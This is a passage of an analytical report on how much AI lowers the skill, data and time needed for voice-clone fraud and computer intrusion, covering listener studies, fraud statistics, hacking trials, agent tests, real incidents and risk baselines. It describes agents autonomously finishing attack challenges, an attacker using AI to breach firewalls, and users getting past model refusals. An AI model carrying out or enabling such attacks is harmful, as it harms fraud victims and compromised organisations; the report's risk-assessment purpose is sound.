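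Developers then began to train one model on many speakers and adapt it to each new speaker with further training. This usually took tens of minutes of speech per speaker, according to Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, use "few-shot" only for adaptation with five minutes of speech or less, partly because longer recordings are hard to obtain in real life. They call a method "zero-shot" if it needs a short clip and no further training.

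Jia and colleagues at Google built an early zero-shot system using a network trained for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They trained this network on 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people. The recordings could be noisy and needed no transcripts. The network learned to turn any recording into 256 numbers that describe the voice, like the embeddings used for faces. A second network, trained on far fewer speakers, used these numbers to predict how the voice would read a given text, and a third produced the audio. Because the first network had already learned how voices differ, the system needed only enough speech from a new speaker to estimate the numbers for that voice.

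That took about three seconds. Listeners rated how similar the clone sounded to the real speaker, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Seconds of speech supplied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the real speaker | 2.85 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.28 | 3.18 |

For comparison, two real recordings of one person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. The best clone's score was therefore only about 44% of the way from 2.25 to 4.67, and more speech didn't help. Jia and colleagues attributed this to the 256 numbers being too few to hold much more about a voice.

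More data about other people did help, as with faces. In a separate test, increasing the number of speakers used to train the first network from about 1,200 to 18,000, and enlarging the network, raised similarity from 2.23 to 3.03.

In 2023, a system called VALL-E replaced the narrow description of the voice with the recording itself. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) explains that the system turns sound into a sequence of codes and treats speech as a language-modelling problem. VALL-E continues a recording by predicting the next code, much as a chatbot continues a text by predicting the next word. If the recording is of Ann, the most likely continuation is Ann reading the words the user typed. Because the model uses the whole clip, it can also carry over her emotion and the sound of the room. Three seconds of speech were enough, according to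 *VALL-E 2* (2024), which presents a successor that reached parity with human speech.

### Requirement curves from 2026

At least four studies published in 2026 measured how a cloned voice's likeness to the original speaker changes with the length of the clip. Kumar and colleagues asked paid listeners to rate the likeness, while the other three teams used software that compares embeddings. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that generates video and sound together. *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small English system, and *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system intended partly for telephone assistants.

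| | Seconds of speech | Likeness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikheev and colleagues | From about 1 | Rises until about 4 seconds, then levels off | Software |
| Kumar and colleagues | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3.87, 3.94, 4.02, 4.03 | Listeners, 1 to 5 |
| Ma and colleagues | 3, 6, 12, 24 | 0.378, 0.448, 0.518, 0.569 | Software, up to 1 |
| Saygili and colleagues | 5, then 20 to 30 | 0.56, then 0.64 to 0.67 | Software, up to 1 |

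Listeners' ratings rise only slightly, from 3.87 at two seconds to 4.03 at eight. The margins of error (0.10 and 0.09) just overlap, so even this rise is not certain.

Ma and colleagues' curve is still rising at 24 seconds. Each of the first two doublings of the clip adds 0.07 and the third adds 0.05, and all 30 speakers had a better clone at 24 seconds than at three. The true curve is probably steeper, because the system also uses a conventional speaker embedding, which the researchers always took from the 24-second clip to isolate the part they were studying. The "three-second" clones therefore used some information from the other 21 seconds, which someone with only three seconds of speech wouldn't have.

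The Turkish system improves as the clip lengthens to 20 or 30 seconds, then fails with longer clips. Speech-recognition software got 47% of the characters wrong when transcribing speech cloned from a 60-second clip, and 90% wrong with a 120-second clip. This test covered only four speakers.

### Why the curves disagree

Ma and colleagues report a similarity score of 0.569 at 24 seconds of speech, and Saygili and colleagues report 0.56 at five seconds. The two teams compared voices with different networks, each with its own scale, so the similar scores don't show that the Turkish system needs a fifth as much speech. Mikheev and colleagues scored one set of clones with three networks and got 0.77, 0.94 and 0.87.

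Even the ranking of systems can depend on the network. One system that Mikheev and colleagues tested beat another 0.64 to 0.58 on the first network but lost 0.85 to 0.92 on the second. A clone also tends to score higher against the clip it was made from than against another recording of the same person, for the same reason that a copied face scores well against its reference photograph. Saygili and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05, even on a single scale.

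The shape of a curve should be easier to compare than its height, but it depends on how the system stores the voice. Kumar and colleagues' system cuts the clip into $T$ short slices, turns each slice $M_t$ into a list of numbers $f(M_t)$, and takes the average:

$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(M_t)$$

An average over slices of speech stabilizes quickly. If the slices varied independently, its error would shrink with the square root of the recording's length, so going from two seconds to eight would halve the error, and halving it again would take 32 seconds. Averaging also discards the order of the slices, which carries much of the information about a person's rhythm.

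Ma and colleagues' system keeps eight lists of numbers instead of one average, and these capture something of how a person talks. With a clip of someone reading slowly, the cloned sentences lasted 13.4% longer than with a clip of the same person reading normally. A longer clip contains more of this information, which may be why their curve keeps rising.

The plateau in Mikheev and colleagues' results most likely comes from how they trained their model. They used clips of no more than four seconds, and the results level off at four seconds, so the model probably never learned to use longer ones. The plateau is therefore weak evidence of how much speech it takes to capture a voice.

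Training the model further on the target's voice can still improve a clone after longer clips have stopped helping. Across four speakers, Saygili and colleagues raised the average score from 0.66 to 0.77 by adapting the model to each voice, which they offer for one to five minutes of speech. But one speaker's clone scored higher after training on 78 seconds (0.72) than on 580 seconds (0.68), perhaps because the shorter sample matched the test recording better.

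At the high end of the range, *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) adapted a model to six people with between 3.5 and 18.5 hours of speech each. The likeness improved for all six, but the estimated sound quality dropped for the two people with the most data, whose recordings varied little in loudness and quality. Purwar and Choudhary think variety matters more than quantity, because the model learns the flaws of a uniform set of recordings along with the voice.

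### Which threshold matters

None of these scores measures whether a relative would believe the clone. If a likeness of 0.4 on Ma and colleagues' scale is enough to fool a grandmother on the phone, their system needs between three and six seconds of speech, but if it takes 0.55, the system needs about 20.

Lowering the requirement from 30 seconds to three may not add many people to the target pool. Suppose, using invented figures, that among 1,000 people, 20 have an hour of speech online, 600 have at least 30 seconds and 700 have at least three. Lowering the requirement from an hour to 30 seconds exposes 580 more people, while lowering it again to three seconds exposes only 100 more. All four systems can already clone the voice of anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking for half a minute, so the difference between three and 30 seconds matters mainly for people who have very little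 speech online.

Those people may be safer than the number of seconds suggests, because the researchers mostly used clean recordings. When Saygili and colleagues added moderate background noise to the clip, their system skipped between 29% and 49% of the words.

### Whether listeners accept the clone

Listening experiments are closer to the test a fraudster's clone has to pass. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and its original for the same person in about 80% of cases. They recognised AI-generated voices as artificial in only about 60% of cases.

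People often fail to match two genuine recordings of one person, so the rate at which they accept voice clones is hard to interpret without the rate at which they accept genuine recordings. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) measured both rates. It collected almost 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings of 100 American public figures and decided whether both came from the same speaker.

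| What listeners compared with a real recording | Answered "same" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different real recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of that person | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else | 26% |

Listeners rejected the clone 41% of the time, only 10 percentage points more often than they rejected the real person (31%). The clone's rejection rate was about 77% of the way from a stranger's to the real person's, compared with 44% for the clones of 2018. The experiments used different speakers and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the main change since 2018 has been a performance effect.

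The bottom row is a baseline for impersonation without cloning. The "someone else" always had the same gender, a similar accent and roughly the same age as the person they stood in for, so an impostor who met that description and used no technology would have passed about a quarter of the time. Cloning made acceptance 2.3 times as likely. That is a large gain, but much smaller than it would appear if one assumed that nobody could pass without AI.

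Some clones were much more convincing than others. In 26% of the 400 pairs, most listeners rejected the clone, and in another 16% the vote was tied. With only about ten judgments per pair, some of this variation is chance.

Tang and Groh also checked whether software could predict the listeners' answers. The best of 11 models accounted for 61% of the variation that any model could have explained. At the same high software score, listeners accepted clones less often than real recordings. A requirement curve based on software scores may therefore overstate how convincing a clone is.

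In 78% of the trials, the listener didn't correctly name the speaker, so these are mostly judgments about unfamiliar voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* therefore suggests that a clone that fools strangers may not convince a partner or friend, who knows the voice far better. However, Tang and Groh cite research showing that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two different people. A mother has heard her son with a cold, half asleep and in tears, so she may attribute a small oddity in the clone to a similar cause.

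### On the phone, with a frightened listener

A traditional phone line removes much of the evidence. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), the benchmark's simulation of older phone networks keeps only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz, then compresses what is left. The two standard voices in Saygili and colleagues' system have typical pitches of about 120 and 220 hertz, so the line would remove both fundamental frequencies, and a listener would have to infer the pitch from the overtones. The simulation of 4G and 5G calls keeps frequencies from 50 to 7,000 hertz.

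A phone line can hide flaws in a clone. It also makes real callers sound less like themselves, which people have learned to tolerate. Tang and Groh's listeners heard recordings that hadn't passed through a phone line, so clones might do better on a call than the 59% in that experiment. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with phone audio.

The situation in which someone hears a cloned voice probably affects how convincing it must be even more than the phone line does. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) found 12 earlier papers that measure how well people tell real speech from fake, and describes the usual procedure as playing one clip and asking the listener to label it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most such clips are short and lack context, and instead uses synthetic and human voices in realistic scam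 scripts.

A father who answers the phone and hears what sounds like his daughter sobbing about a car accident has no second clip to compare and no reason to ask whether the voice is synthetic. He is thinking about the accident and assumes from the first words that the caller is his daughter. The clone only has to avoid giving him a reason to doubt that, perhaps for a few seconds before a supposed lawyer takes over the call, and he can attribute anything that sounds wrong to her crying. For this use, the clips of two or three seconds at the bottom of the curves may be enough.

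Careful listening wouldn't protect a listener much. In Tang and Groh's study, listeners judged the voice to be the same for 69% of real recordings and 59% of clones, so a voice that seems to match is very weak evidence that the recording is real.

### The FBI's figures for 2025

The FBI's figures for 2025 don't show a wave of fraud using relatives' cloned voices, even if a few seconds of speech can produce a voice that many people accept. The bureau recorded 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the roughly $20.9 billion in losses reported that year. These AI-related losses cover every use of AI, including many that involve no cloned voice. The FBI attributed just over $5 million of them, less than 1%, to distress scams, in which the caller poses as a relative or friend in trouble.

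One reading is that the voice was never what limited these scams. The caller also needs to know who the victim's relatives are, reach the victim when the real relative can't be contacted, sustain the story and get the money out. Herley's argument about money mules applies here as much as to stolen passwords. Distress scams worked before cloning existed, with a human impostor and a poor phone connection. If a quarter of listeners accept a stranger of the right age and accent, and crying explains away the mismatch for the rest, a better voice may add little.

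The other reading is that scammers are using voice clones but nobody recognises them. The FBI's count relies on victims to report that AI was involved. A mother who later reaches her son learns that the caller was an impostor, but not whether the voice was cloned, and the police can't tell either without a recording.

Mislabelling can also inflate the count. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that its 1,768 participants were worse at recognising real speech than at spotting most kinds of fake. Someone who has read about voice cloning may well report a clone after a call from a skilled human impersonator. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners spotted about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Victims' reports are therefore unlikely to become much more reliable with practice.

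If victims noticed a clone 60% of the time, as in Barrington and colleagues' study, correcting for the clones they missed would raise the figure to about $8 million. For cloned relatives to account for even 1% of all reported losses, the true amount would have to be about 40 times what the FBI recorded. Victims may notice a convincing clone far less than 60% of the time, but they would have to miss nearly all of them to explain a factor of 40. Unreported cases could add more, although people fail to report other kinds of fraud too. The first reading seems more likely to explain most of the gap.

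Better data could separate the two. Unrecognised clones would still be counted as ordinary distress scams, so the total for all distress scams, with or without AI, should have risen as cloning became easy. If that total has stayed flat, hidden clones can't be adding much to reported losses.

Investigators could also check whether the relatives whom callers impersonate have more speech online than similar people whom nobody impersonated. If clones are common, they should, because cloning a voice requires a recording that a human impostor doesn't need. This test works even if no victim can recognise a clone, though it would need to allow for fraudsters who use social media to learn about families.

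Saved voicemails would be more direct evidence if software could reliably identify clones in phone audio. The detection benchmark has a telephone version, but nobody had published results on it by November 2026.

If the main limit on these scams is collecting the money, easier cloning might produce many more distress calls, and more people who believe them, with hardly any increase in losses. The FBI's figures would miss most of this change, because people who lose no money have little reason to file a complaint. A household survey could ask about failed calls as well as successful ones.

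## What happens when hacking needs less skill and time

Breaking into a computer mostly takes skill and time, unlike faking a person, which takes material about that person. AI has reduced the need for both skill and time since 2025. The size of the effect is hard to measure, partly because unskilled hackers already had a lot of help before AI.

### What novices could do before AI

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Since the early 2000s, security testers have published exploit frameworks, which are collections of ready-made exploits with a common set of controls. The user doesn't have to find the flaw or write the code. Testers use these frameworks to check their clients' defences, but criminals can download them too. People with even less skill can rent malicious software from its makers for a fee or a share of the takings.

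Attackers who depend on other people's code have long been called "script kiddies". *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes them as unable to exploit even known flaws without code from more skilled programmers. They could exploit flaws with that code, so the baseline for an unskilled attacker was already well above zero.

Ready-made code works only in the situations its author foresaw. If the target runs a different version of the software, or the attack stops with an unfamiliar error message, a script kiddie is stuck. A chatbot can explain the error and rewrite the code. An AI agent, which runs commands and reads the results itself, can also keep trying after many failures, even if the user understands none of them. AI adds much less where a ready-made tool already works. It also doesn't solve the later problems of a crime,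 such as getting the money out, which Herley thought was often harder than breaking in.

### A trial with the chatbots of 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people who aren't expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Only half of them could use AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

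The tasks formed three attack chains, each a series of challenges that together made up a complete attack on a practice system. The tasks involved working across a network, taking control of an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws. Participants had eight hours.

AI had little measurable effect on whether people finished, and the estimates were generally not statistically significant for any skill group. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. If the trial had about 39 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be roughly plus or minus 20 points, so the real gain could have been anywhere from zero to almost 40 points.

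Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. They may also understate how much AI helped, because they compare only people who finished. The novices who finished without AI were presumably the most skilled, while those who finished with it probably included some weaker ones.

The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but it didn't make every later step easier. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar effect in an undergraduate with years of experience running computer systems but none in hacking. An AI agent framework helped her early on by providing an overview and some structure.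 She was the study's only subject and co-wrote the paper, so her case illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common it is.

As in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, help with the first stage that hardly affects completion now could raise it much more later. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50% of novices pass the first stage without AI and 80% pass it with AI, but only 10% of those who pass can finish the rest. AI then raises completion from 5% to 8%, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect. If a later tool allowed 90% of those who pass to finish the rest, the same early help would raise completion from 45% to 72%.

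RAND's trial tested the models with their safeguards on, whereas the biology trial had them off. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so about one in five AI users lost time to repeated refusals. This is the right test for a developer who wants to know how much uplift its product gives as sold. It is less informative about an attacker who runs an open model privately and never gets a refusal.

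### The same challenges with AI agents

Sperisen and colleagues, also at RAND, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, running two newer models.

| | Trial with people | Re-test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to January 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| AI used | Chatbots based on 2025 models | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Who did the work | 157 participants, half of them with AI | The agent, under light supervision |
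| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agents solved all of them |
| Cost of AI | | Under $20 for all the challenges together |

The researchers typed instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only to deal with hung processes. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out complex attack tasks that fairly technical people could not complete in 2025.

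That conclusion goes a little beyond the test, since the people supervising the agent were researchers who had designed a study around these challenges. A real novice might not notice that a process had hung, or might give the agent the wrong goal. In at least one case, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. The practice systems also had no defenders who might have noticed and stopped the attack. Still, these limitations are small compared with the change from near-universal failure in eight hours to success in under one hour.

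Models have also made progress on larger practice networks. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used during the attempt, with no sign of levelling off, so each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount of progress. An attacker can therefore replace some skill with money by buying more computing power, but each additional step costs more than the one before.

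### When the user is the bottleneck

A hacking contest suggests why agents succeeded where people with chatbots had failed. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 volunteers from among the 95 people in a 24-hour university event. The volunteers could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers analysed the 2,299 messages in those conversations. The volunteers' own poor prompting and failure to supply context, rather than the model's reasoning, usually held them back. Novices often just repeated the same request and hoped for a better answer.

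The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The best one scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place overall, and cost $96.32 to run. Because it wrote its own prompts and chose its own tools, its results didn't depend on a novice knowing what to ask.

Skill in using AI could partly replace skill in hacking even without an agent. Participants who knew little about hacking but had often used AI on security problems got competitive scores, while some with intermediate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. A chatbot may therefore have done more to change which skill an attacker needed than to remove the need for skill. However, each of these groups had only a few people, and they rated their own expertise.

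Results from another contest, NeuroGrid, are evidence against the idea that AI helps novices most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in this 72-hour event with 36 challenges, the 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than the 958 human-only teams. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the experienced teams made the sizeable gains, and less-skilled teams had weaker results.

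The teams chose whether to use AI, so the comparison could partly reflect differences between the teams that used it and those that didn't. It also concerns agents directed by people, and a weak team can misdirect an agent that would have done better alone. In the RAND re-test, however, the humans contributed almost nothing. Who benefits most from these tools may therefore depend on how many decisions are left to the user, and novices should gain more as that number falls.

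### Six hundred firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a person or small group with limited skill who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The devices had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second check on the user's identity. Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls.

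The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work and write tools. The investigators would normally expect so much custom software to come from a well-resourced team. In several organisations, the attacker then copied complete databases of login details and targeted backup systems, which can be a preparation for ransomware.

AI made up for only some of the attacker's missing skill. The attacker couldn't fix an exploit that didn't work or adapt when a network differed from the plan, and mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attack paths. When a network was well protected, they moved on to an easier one.

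Amazon could reconstruct all this because the attacker had left plans, code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. This is a single case, and a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden. Novices who use AI but fail to break into any system also go unreported.

There is no comparison group either. Trying weak passwords on many devices is an old technique, and the attacker relied on published tools as well as AI-written ones. AWS's informed opinion is that an attack on this scale would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team, but some of the 600 break-ins could well have happened without AI.

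### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. The analysis includes only those with enough detail to match the user's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

Each account received a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for how far the model and its interface could enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

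Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The share also depends on how many low-risk accounts enter the sample. Suppose the first period had 33 riskier accounts and 67 low-risk ones, and the second had the same 33 but only 26 low-risk ones. The riskier share would rise from 33% to 56%. Part of the score also reflects what the model can do, so a more capable model could raise the scores of users who hadn't changed.

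Requests shifted somewhat. Help with finding accounts inside a network the user had already entered rose by 8.9%, while help with phishing fell by 8.6%. But users still mostly got help with preparation. About 67% of users had help writing malicious software, and only 6.5% had help moving deeper into a victim's network.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled on about 20. Anthropic takes the small gap as a sign that AI now performs technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

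That may be right, but the way Anthropic chose the accounts could also have narrowed the gap. A novice who tried two things and gave up would rarely leave enough detail to enter the sample. The count doesn't measure whether the techniques worked, and there is no matching count from before AI. Guru and colleagues suggest that 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago, but they don't test this against older data.

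The account with the highest possible score belonged to a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many techniques as its 30, but it stood out because the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the operation on its own. This looks more like a capable group improving its performance than novices gaining new access.

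### Why the trial and the incidents differ

The RAND trial found no clear gain in completed attacks, yet an attacker of limited skill got into 600 devices with AI's help. Newer models probably don't explain much of this contrast, because the break-ins began while the trial was still running.

The choice of targets explains more of the difference between the two results. RAND's participants had to get past the defenses of a fixed set of systems, whereas the attacker could skip any system that was hard to break into. The two sources agree on well-protected networks, where the attacker failed much as the participants had.

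The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose 0.5% of devices have a weak enough password. A novice who gets one device at random will almost always fail, and a trial with 80 such novices in each group might well record no successes. Someone whose software tries 120,000 devices can expect to get into 600. In Murray and colleagues' four factors, the trial measured the probability of success $p$ against hard targets, while the firewall campaign succeeded by making a huge number of attempts $a$, each with a tiny $p$.

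The people also differed in persistence. Study participants can give up after a frustrating afternoon and lose nothing, while the firewall attacker kept going for more than five weeks, probably in the hope of money. Because only persistent people cause incidents, incidents are a poor guide to what an average novice can do. But persistent people are the ones defenders have to worry about, and a trial's average result may understate the danger from them.

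The trial accurately found that almost nobody with a 2025 chatbot could complete the harder tasks, but that finding is out of date for anyone with a 2026 agent.

Safeguards may keep some of that capability from novices. According to Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), updated in late October, every US provider of leading models that the consultancy tested now restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. Attackers can avoid these restrictions by using open models. If open models still trail closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI measured, they should have matched the agents of April 2026 by about November.

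### Time as a requirement for both sides

The discovery of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, shows what happens when an attack takes less time to develop. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. That was reasonable only while the bugs remained too difficult to exploit.

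In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to develop working attacks. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that they did so through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. The researchers were experts, so AI had improved what skilled people could do. But a finished exploit can later spread to unskilled people, as the contents of an exploit framework do.

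Repairing PHP also took time. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, and that those involved kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks. They planned to give the fix to the largest web hosts before releasing it publicly on 21 October. Secrecy mattered because, as Krazit points out, current models can quickly produce exploits for newly discovered flaws.

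News of the flaws leaked a day early, when their reference numbers appeared on forums and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. Many website operators took their sites offline as a precaution.

Even a perfectly timed release gives attackers something to work with. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a patch is itself a roadmap to the flaw it repairs. Attackers can study it and then target systems whose owners haven't installed it yet. If $U_0$ systems are vulnerable at release and the number halves every $h$ days, the number still vulnerable after $t$ days is

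$$U(t) = U_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose a million servers are vulnerable at first and the number halves every ten days:

| Days attackers need to develop an exploit | Servers still vulnerable when it is ready |
|---|---|
| 30 | 125,000 |
| 10 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 933,000 |

If AI cuts the attackers' time from 30 days to one, they find about seven and a half times as many vulnerable servers. To get that number back to 125,000, defenders would have to halve it every eight hours instead of every ten days. Giving large hosts the fix before release lowers $U_0$ rather than speeding up the halving. If those hosts ran 80% of the servers and had all installed the fix before release, no more than 200,000 servers would be vulnerable, however fast the attackers were.

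Some attackers started before the patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity shortly after the release. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers made the early attempts after either stealing details of the flaws or finding them independently. The audit helped these attackers if they stole the details. But if they found the flaws independently, they might have attacked without any audit, and the ten weeks of work gave defenders a fix they would otherwise have lacked.

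The wave of successful mass attacks that many people expected had not arrived by the end of October. That would fit the reports of mass activity if attackers tried many servers but got into few. Whittaker credits the work done in advance with the large hosts, and adds that the flaws were hard to exploit, which probably held most attackers back. The damage was more selective. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls and attributes the campaign to hackers linked to China.

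According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), AI helped researchers build the attacks and helped defenders test their repairs. But other parts of defence have not sped up to match. Whittaker notes that the foundation that maintains PHP is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. Millions of websites and servers remained unpatched at the end of October, so even an attacker who needed months to develop an exploit could still find vulnerable targets.

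## Which baseline the uplift is measured against

How much a new system adds depends on what attackers could already do, such as pay a stranger a dollar for a fake or download a free exploit framework. An evaluator has to decide which of these alternatives to count, and that choice alone can reduce a large measured uplift to none.

### The case for measuring only the difference

The best-known argument for marginal assessment comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which deals with general-purpose AI models whose weights anyone can download. They define marginal risk as the extra risk to society from such a model compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. Put as premises, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

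1. Harm that would have happened anyway is not an effect of the release.
2. Existing tools show what would have happened anyway.
3. Existing defences, and any that people can readily add, will stop part of what the model makes possible.
4. The harm that remains is the right measure of the release's risk.

The method gives different results for different harms. For automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. For altered sexual images, they judged it considerable. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot using older techniques had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models made it much easier for non-experts to depict a specific person, and the models could run on a phone or laptop, beyond the developer's control.

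One objection to marginal assessment is that some harms have more causes than they need. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without their mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. A defender of marginal assessment can reply that blame is separate from prediction, and that one owner acting alone couldn't have saved the worker. That is a good reply for a developer deciding alone, but a government that could make all five owners protect their workers needs a baseline in which they all do.

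The premise about existing tools is weaker, because attackers don't necessarily use a tool just because it exists. Williams and colleagues point out that, for the premise to hold, attackers must know about the tool and be able to switch to it easily. They must also gain nothing from combining it with the new model, which is unlikely if the two have different strengths. On X, Grok could already undress people in photographs before the edit button arrived, yet its output at least tripled afterwards. Defenders can rightly answer that this is an argument for choosing the baseline more carefully, but the evaluator then has to find out what attackers actually do, which is much harder than listing the available tools.

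Defences also have limited capacity. A police unit can't investigate 20 times as many cases the way a spam filter can check 20 times as many emails. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and warn that AI-made child abuse material may overwhelm law enforcement. They respond by considering how defences will adapt as well as how they work now, which makes the result depend on a forecast. For example, their low rating for flaw-finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

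Finally, a small increase in risk can add to a total that is already unacceptable. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat marginal risk as enough to decide whether to release a model, since it leaves out the model's benefits and unforeseen dangers. But even as one consideration among several, marginal risk can mislead when many developers rely on it one after another.

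### Five baselines for one photo editor

Suppose a company releases an editor that needs one photograph of a person. Over the next year, 400 people in a city each use it to make one humiliating fake of someone they know. The table compares that total with five baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | What people would use instead | Fakes without the editor | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | Retouching by hand | 10 | 390 |
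| Web search | Retouching by hand, with online tutorials and paid retouchers | 40 | 360 |
| The world of 2021 | The same, plus face-swap software that needs hundreds of pictures | 70 | 330 |
| The tools attackers actually use | A clumsy app that many of them already have | 250 | 150 |
| The best existing tool | A rival editor that is just as good | 400 | 0 |

Only the 150 estimates what this release changes. The zero means that the editor does nothing new, but it is the uplift only if all 400 people would otherwise have found the rival editor. The 330 measures what image tools from all companies have added since 2021. It would be unfair to blame the editor for all of that, but the figure would be useful to a legislator considering rules for every image editor.

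Even 150 could be too high. If those 150 people would have found the rival editor six months later, and fakes are spread evenly over the year, the release causes about 75 extra fakes in the first year and none after that.

A baseline can also be hypothetical. If the company is choosing between publishing the editor's weights and running the editor as an online service, it should compare the two. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that the closed version is safe, because users can get around its safeguards too.

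Some baselines are also easier to estimate than others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without language models, because that baseline can be estimated from past frequencies, case studies and incident reports. This advantage is shrinking as attackers use AI more, since recent records no longer describe a world without it. A baseline that includes attackers' current tools requires newer evidence, which attackers have strong reasons to hide.

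### How small steps add up

Suppose a rule allows a release only if it raises the expected number of attacks by no more than 25% over what existing tools already make possible. Five releases then each raise that number by 15%.

| Release | Attacks a year | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | | |
| 1 | 115 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 132 | 15% | 32% |
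| 3 | 152 | 15% | 52% |
| 4 | 175 | 15% | 75% |
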